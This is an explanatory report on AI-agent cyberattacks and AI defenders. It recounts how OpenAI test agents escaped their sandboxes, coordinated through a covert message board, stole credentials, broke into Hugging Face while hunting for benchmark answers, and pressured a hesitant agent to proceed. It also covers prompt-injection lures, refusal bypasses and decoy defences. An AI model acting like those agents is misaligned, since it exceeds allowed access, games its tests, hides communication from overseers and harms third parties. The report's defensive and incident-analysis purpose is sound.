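# Using AI to detect and contain attacks by AI agents, and the defender's dependence on model developers

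## What AI-agent attacks and AI defenders are

An AI-agent attack is a computer intrusion in which AI systems choose and carry out most of the steps, whether or not a person directed them. Switzerland confirmed its first five in November 2026. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Organisations that face such attacks increasingly use their own AI systems to sort alarms, work out what an intruder did and sometimes shut the intruder out. A few companies make the strongest models for this work, and models from some of those companies have also carried out attacks, so a bank or hospital that buys AI protection may be relying on the same model that attacked it.

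The defender is the organisation under attack and the people who protect it. The developer is the company that trained a model and usually serves it to customers.

### AI agents

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It plans, acts, sees the result and acts again. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides this loop into eight stages. For example, an agent told to read a file on a locked server takes in the instruction, looks up anything useful in its memory, reasons about what it has, and breaks the goal into sub-tasks. It then picks a command, runs it, reads the result (often an error message) and judges its progress before starting the loop again. An agent can pick, run and read many times under one plan, and simple agents skip the planning and self-assessment.

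The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its memory and tools and decides when to stop. Shahriar and colleagues found that the offensive power of many research agents comes from the scaffold, and that the bare model often refuses the same task when asked directly. A scaffold can also divide the work among several agents, most commonly a planner that breaks up the task and executors that carry out the pieces.

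Agents differ in how much they may do without human approval. On the survey's scale, a level 0 system only makes recommendations, and a level 1 system assists a person who does the work. A level 2 system carries out parts of a job alone but waits for approval at critical points, while a level 3 system plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The scale measures authority, not ability, so the same model can be at level 1 in one product and level 3 in another.

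An agent reads whatever its tools return, so anyone who can put text in front of it can try to steer it. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them. An agent that investigates a break-in is exposed to this risk because it has to read files that the intruder wrote.

### The stages of an intrusion

Intruders begin with reconnaissance, finding out what machines a target has and what software they run. They then get in through a flaw in an internet-facing program, a stolen password or a deceived employee. This usually gives them an ordinary account with few rights, so they look for a way to gain more privileges, ideally those of an administrator. They then move from machine to machine, which is called lateral movement, until they reach something worth having. Finally, they steal data or encrypt it for ransom. During the attack, a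 careful intruder also creates a way back in. Much of this depends on credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that computers use to recognise who may do what.

Defenders have the time between an attack's stages to limit the damage. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported in 2025 that intruders took about 48 minutes on average to get from the first machine to a second. Sophos, another security company, reported that intruders first tried to compromise the central directory of accounts about eleven hours after entry and stole data about three days after entry.

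In tests, agents now perform all of these stages. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines and an attack route of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to finish the route, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10, and in 3 of 10 it also solved a second network that no model had solved before, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

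These networks were easy targets in some respects. The agent began with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems. It has since built three networks with stronger security. Models do well on those too, though the two leading models whose results AISI published in December 2026 both failed to complete the hardest one.

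AI models are quickly becoming able to complete longer tasks. AISI rates each of its shorter test tasks by the time a human expert would need, then estimates the longest task a model can complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two leading models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also beat that trend. They succeeded so often on the longest of these tasks that the test could barely measure their limits.

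Evidence from attacks on real targets is less complete, since victims and investigators see only traces, but it shows agents at both ends of the sequence. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system, named exploit_agent by Google's analysts, that specialises in entry. When a software maker publishes a fix, the system compares the code before and after, infers the flaw, then writes and runs a program to exploit it. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Defenders who used to have days to install a fix may now have much less time. However, when the makers of PHP, a language behind many websites, fixed two flaws in October 2026, most of the hundreds of supposed exploits that appeared within days did not work.

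Google's analysts believe this was the first attack to run from start to finish with no person involved. They presumably mean deliberate attacks, since OpenAI agents had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

Other agents target credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a campaign that Google traced earlier in 2026. An intruder who already had access to an organisation's cloud systems built an attack framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written playbooks. The framework compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and did its own troubleshooting. The AI search company Perplexity blocked an agent looking for keys to the company's Amazon cloud account. Related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity,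 Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

None of these moves is new. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes the novelty of the Hugging Face intrusion to the operator's speed and autonomy. This is mildly good news for defenders because the old precautions still apply, though they have to work faster and against many more attempts.

Security planners also worry about a larger threat than any of these cases, an agent that could run a campaign against a well-defended network for weeks or months, unsupervised, as capably as ten experienced hackers with a budget of up to a million dollars. Besides breaking in, the agent would have to obtain computing power and money, coordinate copies of itself, avoid detection and shutdown, and adapt when defenders change their methods. States and criminals would have obvious uses for such an agent.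 If its operators lost control of it because of a flaw in its training or sabotage by an enemy, it would become an independent attacker that nobody could call off.

### Three origins of an attack

Who can stop an attack depends on where the attacking model runs and who controls it. A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud company's machines, and customers use it over the internet. Every request passes through those machines, which lets the developer apply safeguards. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen traffic with classifiers (programs that flag dangerous questions and answers), and suspend accounts that break its rules. Many developers also offer vetted access, loosening the safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

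The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Defenders can use such a model without sending their data outside, and no supplier can alter or withdraw it. But most safeguards stop working, because monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Anyone who holds the weights can also often undo the refusal training easily, though sometimes they don't even need to. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusal by asking again.

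An AI-agent attack can start in three ways. In one, a criminal or a state misuses a hosted model, as a group that Anthropic judged to be Chinese state-sponsored did with Anthropic's Claude model in 2025. The developer can stop this by closing the account, but it may not notice the misuse. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, explains why. The attackers' software splits the campaign into small technical jobs that each look like ordinary security work, and a capable group can spread those jobs over several developers so that each sees only a fragment. Irregular concludes that the attack can be recognised from the sequence of actions across accounts and organisations, but not from any single request.

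In another case, the attacker runs an open-weight model, so there is no account for a developer to close. Apart from the attacker, only the defender or the owner of the machines on which the model runs can stop it. How much this matters depends on how good such models are, and they have improved quickly. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. That same month UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation with AISI's American counterpart, placed Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, significantly below the frontier. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next version, with weights public since November, equalled a tightly controlled Anthropic model from June on the three better-secured networks.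 The Moonshot model refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, as Martin (2026) notes in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. A developer's restrictions on a hosted model therefore give defenders some months before attackers can run an equally capable open-weight model, and AISI treats this gap as time to prepare.

An attack can also start without anyone intending it, when a developer's own model acts beyond its task. OpenAI has acknowledged that its own agents compromised Hugging Face after getting out of a test environment. This can also happen to outside testers. In July 2026, agents under test at AISI took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had given them internet access and switched off some of the safeguards that Anthropic and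 OpenAI had built in. Whoever is running the model can end such an attack quickly. AISI stopped the tests, quarantined the systems and disabled access to the models within the day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Responding is harder for the victim, which does not know whom to contact. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and disclosed it publicly without knowing whose agent was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported.

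Real cases can mix these origins. Google's exploit_agent chained frontier models and models on the attackers' own machines, so a ban on its accounts would have disabled only part of it.

### What defenders do, and where AI comes in

A security team works from telemetry, the records that computers and networks produce of their activity, such as who logged in and from where, which programs started, which machines exchanged data, and which keys opened which cloud storage. Detection software searches these records for suspicious patterns and raises alerts, usually far more than people can read. Triage is sorting the alerts into those that need action and those that do not. If an alert is real, the team moves to containment, which means stopping the intruder from going further, for example by cutting a machine off from the network or revoking a stolen credential. The team then repairs the damage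 and investigates how the intruder got in and what they touched, which takes longer.

An AI defender is an AI system that detects, investigates or contains attacks. Triage is a natural first use because it is mostly reading. Hugging Face was already using a language model to sort its telemetry before the July intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the model with helping to raise the alarm. The company then used AI agents to go through the log of the attacker's actions.

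Observers differ on how visible an attacking agent is in telemetry. Google's analysts found that automated tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. Irregular stresses that an agent's commands can look to the target like a busy engineer's ordinary work. Both may be right if each command looks innocent but the number of commands looks suspicious. That would favour a defender able to read many records together, which people do badly.

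Containment is harder to automate. Shahriar and colleagues found that offensive agents are more autonomous than defensive ones, which often have to wait for human approval. Much of this difference is probably due to the consequences of mistakes. An attacker's agent can try another password if one fails, but a defensive agent that revokes the wrong credential may stop a hospital's own systems from working. Requiring approval prevents such accidents, but it also gives a fast intruder extra minutes.

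Before giving a model that sort of authority, a defender will want to know whether the model is sound. It can take the developer's word or rely on an audit, which is an examination of the model, or of the records of its use, by someone other than the developer. Few organisations can carry out an audit, though some states might be able to. Sovereign audit capacity is a state's ability to test and investigate AI models with its own staff, machines and legal powers, without needing the developer's consent. AISI has the staff and the test networks, but it writes that it "received access" to the second, stronger version of Mythos Preview, which suggests that the developer's consent still played a part.

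A defender can depend on a model developer in four ways. It needs evidence from the developer, which holds the fullest record of what a hosted model did during an attack. It needs access, because a hosted defensive model works only while the developer keeps serving it, and safeguards against hacking can also block someone who needs to analyse a hacker's tools. It needs the developer's assurance that the model is sound, as long as nobody else can examine the model closely enough to tell. Finally, it needs a model from the developer that does not share the weaknesses of the attacker's model, because an attacker who uses the same model or a closely related one can find out in private what the defender's copy will miss.

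## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

On Saturday 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, but had not told them to attack another company. Hugging Face shut the agents out on Monday 13 July.

Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published detailed accounts. Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility in a statement on 21 July, and on 26 August it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Each company had an interest in looking competent. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings. However, the account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when,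 comes mainly from OpenAI, because the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process.

### The test and the early warnings

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of its models' abilities, so it ran the test without its usual classifiers. Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with more safeguards. The other was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it carried out most of the intrusion.

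Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally and that could go online to fetch packages.

In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, so Artifactory became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. By 26 May, they had also found a way to make Artifactory fetch things from the internet for them. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

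The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before, and they kept using it until their traffic crashed the service on 4 July.

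The crash led OpenAI to respond more seriously. Its staff found the agents' administrator account, took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and closed the holes they knew about. They resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet by another route and started a new message board.

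Stopping the June run might not have prevented the intrusion, which came from later runs and used a different flaw, but it might have led someone to ask how agents in separate sandboxes were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. It also notes that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their own models also hacked real systems during testing.

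### From one machine to several clusters

Many of the agents were stuck. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. They used it as their base outside OpenAI. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board.

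Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that its users upload. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of these servers expose secrets, including credentials. About eleven and a half hours later, another malicious dataset made a server run an agent's commands. The agents then went through the usual stages of an intrusion. They explored the systems, collected more credentials and spread, eventually running code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, which OpenAI calls workers. They took full control of at least one machine.

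The agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. An old mistake at Hugging Face helped them. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, reports that one of the stolen credentials belonged to a shared connector that had full administrator rights because of a configuration error. A human intruder could have used the same credential. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's lesson that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." Agents can try more routes than people can, and they replace a failed one sooner.

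Hugging Face recovered a log of about 17,600 actions that the agents took from 9 to 13 July. The log includes what they did from their base at Modal, so there was less traffic on Hugging Face's own systems than the total may suggest. According to noze's breakdown, about 4,900 of the actions took place in the two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, and about 7,700 on 11 July alone.

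The agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging platform. They downloaded four private repositories and proposed a change to one private repository, but the change never went into the product. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test called CyberGym.

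The damage was modest for such wide access, probably more because the agents were looking for test answers than because of the defence. An extortionist with administrative access to the same clusters could have tried to encrypt or delete their contents. The agents did not improve their scores. Most already had the correct flag through an easier form of cheating, but they had read that the grader would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

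No person was steering the agents, but they influenced each other. One agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems when it recognised the problem and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Some agents that found the message board refused to join in. Others objected to particular tactics, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the intrusion continued.

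### How Hugging Face responded

In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face credited its AI triage system with raising the alarm by connecting several signals that together pointed to a break-in. However, according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the system did not raise their priority as it should have, and the signals were not connected while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals late.

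Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't say when the alarm came, but it can't have come very early. The last action in the recovered log took place at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. That was about 46 hours after the agents first ran commands on a worker and almost 58 hours after the first secrets leaked. Most of this time fell on a weekend. As one of its fixes, Hugging Face announced that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they did not before. If the tools registered the first leak, a responder paged at that point would have had about 19 hours before the agents gained administrative access.

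This case is decent evidence that AI triage can distinguish an AI-agent attack from everyday noise, but it does not show that AI triage does so quickly or that conventional detection software would have missed the attack. One success also does not show how often AI triage detects such attacks, because an organisation whose triage misses one may have nothing to disclose.

In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, gave a more upbeat account. He told Forlini (2026) that the company had caught the attack before "the initiating humans" became involved, which made it easier to defeat. It turned out that no humans had initiated the attack. By the time the intrusion ended, the agents had also copied private CyberGym data and some of Hugging Face's source code.

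After the alarm, the company had to find out what the agents had touched. Most victims have only their own telemetry, but while fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the base at Modal and could match them with the company's records.

The team's AI agents went through more than 17,000 logged events. They rebuilt the sequence of the attack, listed the credentials that the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, though that is a judgement from experience, since nobody did the same job by hand for comparison. The intruding agents had encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs turned up only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the team recovered the rest after reproducing the encryption key. Finding the rest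 mattered because a company may not revoke a credential if it doesn't know the credential has leaked.

The models that Hugging Face first chose for this work refused to do it. The team had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's disclosure did not name the models, but noze, citing the later timeline, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, the models that refused came from a different developer than the models that carried out the attack.

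The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and did the analysis with a compressed version on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, including live credentials, inside Hugging Face. The company has not said how much time it lost to the refusals. It describes them as an obstacle to the analysis but does not report that they delayed shutting the agents out.

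Hugging Face advised that, before an incident happens, other defenders should choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said the guardrails had "impaired defensive security". Delangue told Forlini that defenders in the middle of an incident can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code, and that open models had let his staff work without asking anyone's permission.

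Delangue's business is built around open models, which gives him a reason to recommend them, but the refusals did happen and the open model did work. It is less clear how many other organisations could do the same. Hugging Face works with open-weight models every day, whereas a hospital would have to find the hardware and staff to run GLM-5.2 and have them ready before an attack.

### Finding out whose agents they were

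The models behind the attack came from inside a developer's own test. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July had left open two other possibilities, a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the news with its own agents, and ExploitGym was still running.

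At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the accounts that Artifactory used. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's research systems. Less than three hours after the alert, they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Nothing yet suggested a link to Hugging Face, and the attack on OpenAI's systems had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

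OpenAI linked the agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account with another company, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that it was responsible.

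Each company therefore had part of the information. Hugging Face knew which credentials the intruder had taken and had at least one piece of evidence pointing to OpenAI, though it is unclear when it found this or whether anyone recognised the name. OpenAI had the agents and the records of what they had done, but it had not searched those records for an attack on Hugging Face. It started looking because the agents had attacked OpenAI itself. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the companies might have taken much longer to find the link.

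In its public disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI described how its models had left the test environment and found a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers. In the next sentence, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught its models attacking Hugging Face.

The August timeline does not support that conclusion. On 19 July, OpenAI internally discovered an attack on its own systems, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI connected the two only with Hugging Face's help. The July sentence is defensible if "this anomalous activity" means the agents' behaviour in general, and in the next paragraph OpenAI did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own infrastructure. But OpenAI did not mention any of the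 warnings from May, June and early July in the statement. It called its findings preliminary, and it may not have connected those warnings by then.

The two documents OpenAI published on 26 August still differ on how much blame it accepts. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have".

Officials may care about the difference. Axios reported that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI that same week, and that other states have asked the company to preserve internal documents. Schneier had already asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under its computer-crime law. He also suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. In the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the discovery of the link to OpenAI,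 nobody outside OpenAI could easily have ruled out that a Chinese company's model was responsible.

OpenAI also said in its July statement that it had admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its vetted-access scheme, and was helping the company's staff use OpenAI's models to improve their defences. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and was already reconstructing it with a model it had chosen itself. It could now also defend itself with models from the developer whose agents had broken in, for as long as OpenAI allowed it. Delangue thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and, in the same statement, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", which would go well beyond a scheme limited to approved users.

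## Detecting and reconstructing an agent's attack with AI

Several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up signs of the July intrusion, but its triage system connected them late. Defenders often miss attacks this way because detection happens in successive steps, and each step discards most of what it receives.

### From telemetry to an alert

Detecting and reconstructing an attack starts with more telemetry than anyone can read. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-minute recording of Windows activity that came to almost 1.8 million log lines. The researchers removed the repetition and kept only which program did what to which file or connection, which left 3,189 lines. Even in this compact form, 400 lines came close to the longest prompt that some language models accept. At 400 lines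 per prompt, a company with ten million events a day would need 25,000 prompts to have a model read them all.

Events therefore first pass through a filter that needs little computing power. This is ordinary software that compares each event with known signs of attack, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file, or with what is normal for that machine or account. AI makes the known signs less useful. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, give the example of PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program that Google documented in 2025. It contained a prompt telling Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire code every hour, so a fingerprint of one version would not match the next.

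A language model triages the filter's alerts. It reads each alert and the surrounding records, then judges whether ordinary activity could explain the alert. Some systems divide this work among several agents. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes one in which the first agent sorts the alerts, the second adds background and the third writes an account that links each claim to a public catalogue of attack methods or software flaws. In a test on 1,000 alerts, 99.6% of the evidence had such a link. A link helps an analyst check a claim, but the claim can still be wrong.

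Many alerts mean little until someone combines them with other records. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web request that tries to make a server run a command to print its list of user accounts. The application's log shows that the request arrived and that the server answered "OK", which it might do even if the command never ran. The operating system's log shows whether the command ran, and the network record shows whether anything resembling the list went out. An analyst needs all three to know that the attack worked. Matching them is awkward because the three sources record time differently and may give the same machine different names. But it seems worthwhile, since *OrgForge-IT* (2026) cites earlier work in which systems that combined email, server and network records raised far fewer false alarms than systems watching one source.

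The last step is to alert a person, and the process often fails there. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and never looked at 67% of them. In a simulated exercise, an AI assistant halved the number of alerts that people had to review.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company records ten million events a day, 1,000 of them hostile. Its filter catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A language model then checks the alerts, keeping 95% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones.

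| | Hostile events | Harmless events | Share that is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| After the filter | 990 | 9,999 | about 9% |
| After the language model | about 940 | about 200 | about 82% |

The odds that an event is hostile start at 1 to 9,999. The filter is 990 times as likely to flag a hostile event as a harmless one (99% divided by 0.1%), so the odds for a flagged event are about 1 to 10. The model is 47.5 times as likely to keep a true alert as a false one (95% divided by 2%), so the odds for an alert it keeps are almost 5 to 1.

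Multiplying like this works only if the two stages err independently, and they may not. An administrator's unusual but legitimate script might set off the filter and also look suspicious to the model. If the model kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 2%, only 32% of the remaining alerts would be genuine.

Real models can have false-positive rates above 2%. When Anand and colleagues gave models harmless stretches of activity from a large public dataset, OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 8% of them as attacks and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 80%. At those rates, about 53% of the alerts GPT-5 flagged would be genuine, compared with about 11% for Gemini, which would make Gemini almost useless as a second stage. The comparison is rough because the researchers scored blocks of log lines instead of single alerts, and both models date from 2025.

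The two stages in the example also miss about 60 of the 1,000 hostile events. That may not matter much, because an intrusion usually leaves many traces and the defender may need only one. Suppose an intruder has to make 30 moves, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The intruder would finish unnoticed about 21% of the time. If the chance per move is 10%, this falls to about 4%.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues use a similar result from earlier modelling to argue that governments and companies should prioritise detection. They see four ways to counter attacking agents: slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, harden targets, detect attacks and disrupt attackers. Detection helps with the others, since defenders must notice an intruder before they can evict it or shut down its servers. It is also the least understood of the four. Few people have studied the traces that agents leave,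 and governments have almost no data on how often agents attack.

The argument for more research is convincing, but the benefit to a defender depends on what happens after an alert.

 

An operator with thousands of agents can replace any it loses. Detection also shouldn't replace ordinary security fixes. At Hugging Face, for example, correcting the over-privileged credential would have taken less work than catching whoever used it.

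### Telling an agent from a person

A defender who knows that an intruder is an AI agent can expect it to move quickly and may be able to exploit its weaknesses. Four signs can help identify an agent, though attackers can hide each of them, and each may disappear as agents improve.

The most obvious sign of an AI agent is speed. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested for it with a decoy server that measured how quickly visitors responded. Ordinary attack scripts are also fast, so the server's text contained hidden instructions. A script would ignore them and a person would be unlikely to follow them, but a language model might. By early 2026 the server had received more than 21 million connection attempts. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, 14 of the visitors looked like AI agents, and three of those both responded quickly and followed the hidden instructions. Agents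 may have been rare, or they may have seldom targeted such a low-value server. An agent can also evade the timing test by waiting before it replies.

Agents can also make many attempts in parallel. The group that misused Claude in 2025 targeted about 30 organisations, several at the same time. Each victim sees only its own part of a campaign, and an attacker can spread its attempts over many accounts and addresses. A hostile agent can also blend in with a company's own AI agents, which work quickly and in parallel too. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose giving legitimate agents a verifiable digital identity, so that defenders could notice one doing something outside its job. This would help less against an agent that steals an identity or uses a web browser as a person would.

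A third sign of AI is the kind of errors it makes, though some of these are already becoming less common. In 2025, AI-written reports of imaginary flaws flooded the programmes that pay people for finding bugs. By 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were receiving more reports of real flaws than they had before AI, even though many reports still came from AI.

Planted text is also losing its effect. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 fixed lures, including hidden instructions, fake accounts and misleading files, on six models. On average, the lures affected fewer than a fifth of an agent's first 20 steps. The agents ignored lures unrelated to what they were trying to do, and dropped others after one or two checks.

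### Decoys for AI attackers

A honeypot is a decoy system that exists only to attract intruders. Since it has no legitimate users, almost anyone who touches it is suspicious, which largely avoids false alarms, but it can't detect an attacker who never touches it. Good decoys fool even experts. In one study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, all 120 professional testers engaged with the decoys on a network, including those who had been warned about them.

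Fixed decoys work less well on agents, so AgentSnare builds its decoy as the attacker explores. When an agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model invents one that fits what the agent seems to be looking for. A conventional program records every invented fact, so a password that appears in one file still works an hour later. To train the model, the researchers simulated attacks, generated several decoys at each step and kept the one that held the attacker's attention best.

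Researchers tested AgentSnare on 15 web applications with known flaws, using four attacking models that each had three attempts at every application. Without a defence, the attackers succeeded in 29 of the 60 pairings of model and application. Using all 13 fixed lures together made no difference. An older decoy system reduced the number to 19, a decoy system that used a language model to 13, and AgentSnare to zero. AgentSnare's decoy took up 49.9% of the attackers' actions, and once an agent had entered it, 57.2% of its later actions took place there. Of the agents' reports that they had completed the task, 89.5% relied on evidence from the decoy.

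The real application stayed reachable throughout, so this defence works only while the agent is drawn to the decoy instead. It is therefore important to test it against an attacker that knows about decoys. The researchers tried one that constantly checked for them, and it too failed to break into any application. But it ran on GPT-5.4, which had broken into only three of the 15 applications without any defence, so the result is weak evidence that AgentSnare can stop such an attacker.

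*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a defence that cuts the attacker off from the real application. Before any attack, one AI agent reads the application's source code and lists the places an intruder is likely to try, and another designs fake pages and credentials. During an attack, fixed software watches each visitor. If a visitor requests a fake page, uses a fake credential or sends an apparent attack to one of the listed places, the software sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

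Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 applications without the defence and 5 with it. The researchers also tested ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. Its successes fell from 20 of 40 to none, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 applications that had not been used in designing the defence, they fell from 15 to none.

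On 14 of the 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones, ARTEX's attacks still worked, but on the copy. The software typically identified ARTEX within six requests and half a minute. In one run, however, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests, all to a page that did not exist, before it opened a decoy and was identified. An attacker that went straight to the right flaw might have got in before the software identified it.

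Across this defence and a more elaborate version, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it had correctly identified something else as a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs. This may mean that stronger models are harder to fool, but the two attackers also differed in their software and instructions.

These are impressive results for a defence that cost about $2 per application to plan, but the researchers did not compare it with simply blocking the visitors it identified. An attacker can detect a block at once and change its address, so diverting it may work better, but the study can't show this. The researchers also gave each attacker its own entrance, so the software never had to pick it out from among customers or recognise it after a change of address. A simulated ordinary visitor never ended up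 on the copy, but it only followed links. A real customer who logs in, searches and uploads files might look more suspicious, and the software had no way to send a misidentified customer back.

The two systems also make defenders depend on model developers in different ways. AgentSnare's small model is open-weight and runs on a single graphics card. The Gingerbread House used Claude Opus 4.8 to plan its decoys but needed no model during an attack. A defender could therefore lose access to Claude and still use the decoys already in place.

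### How well models investigate attacks

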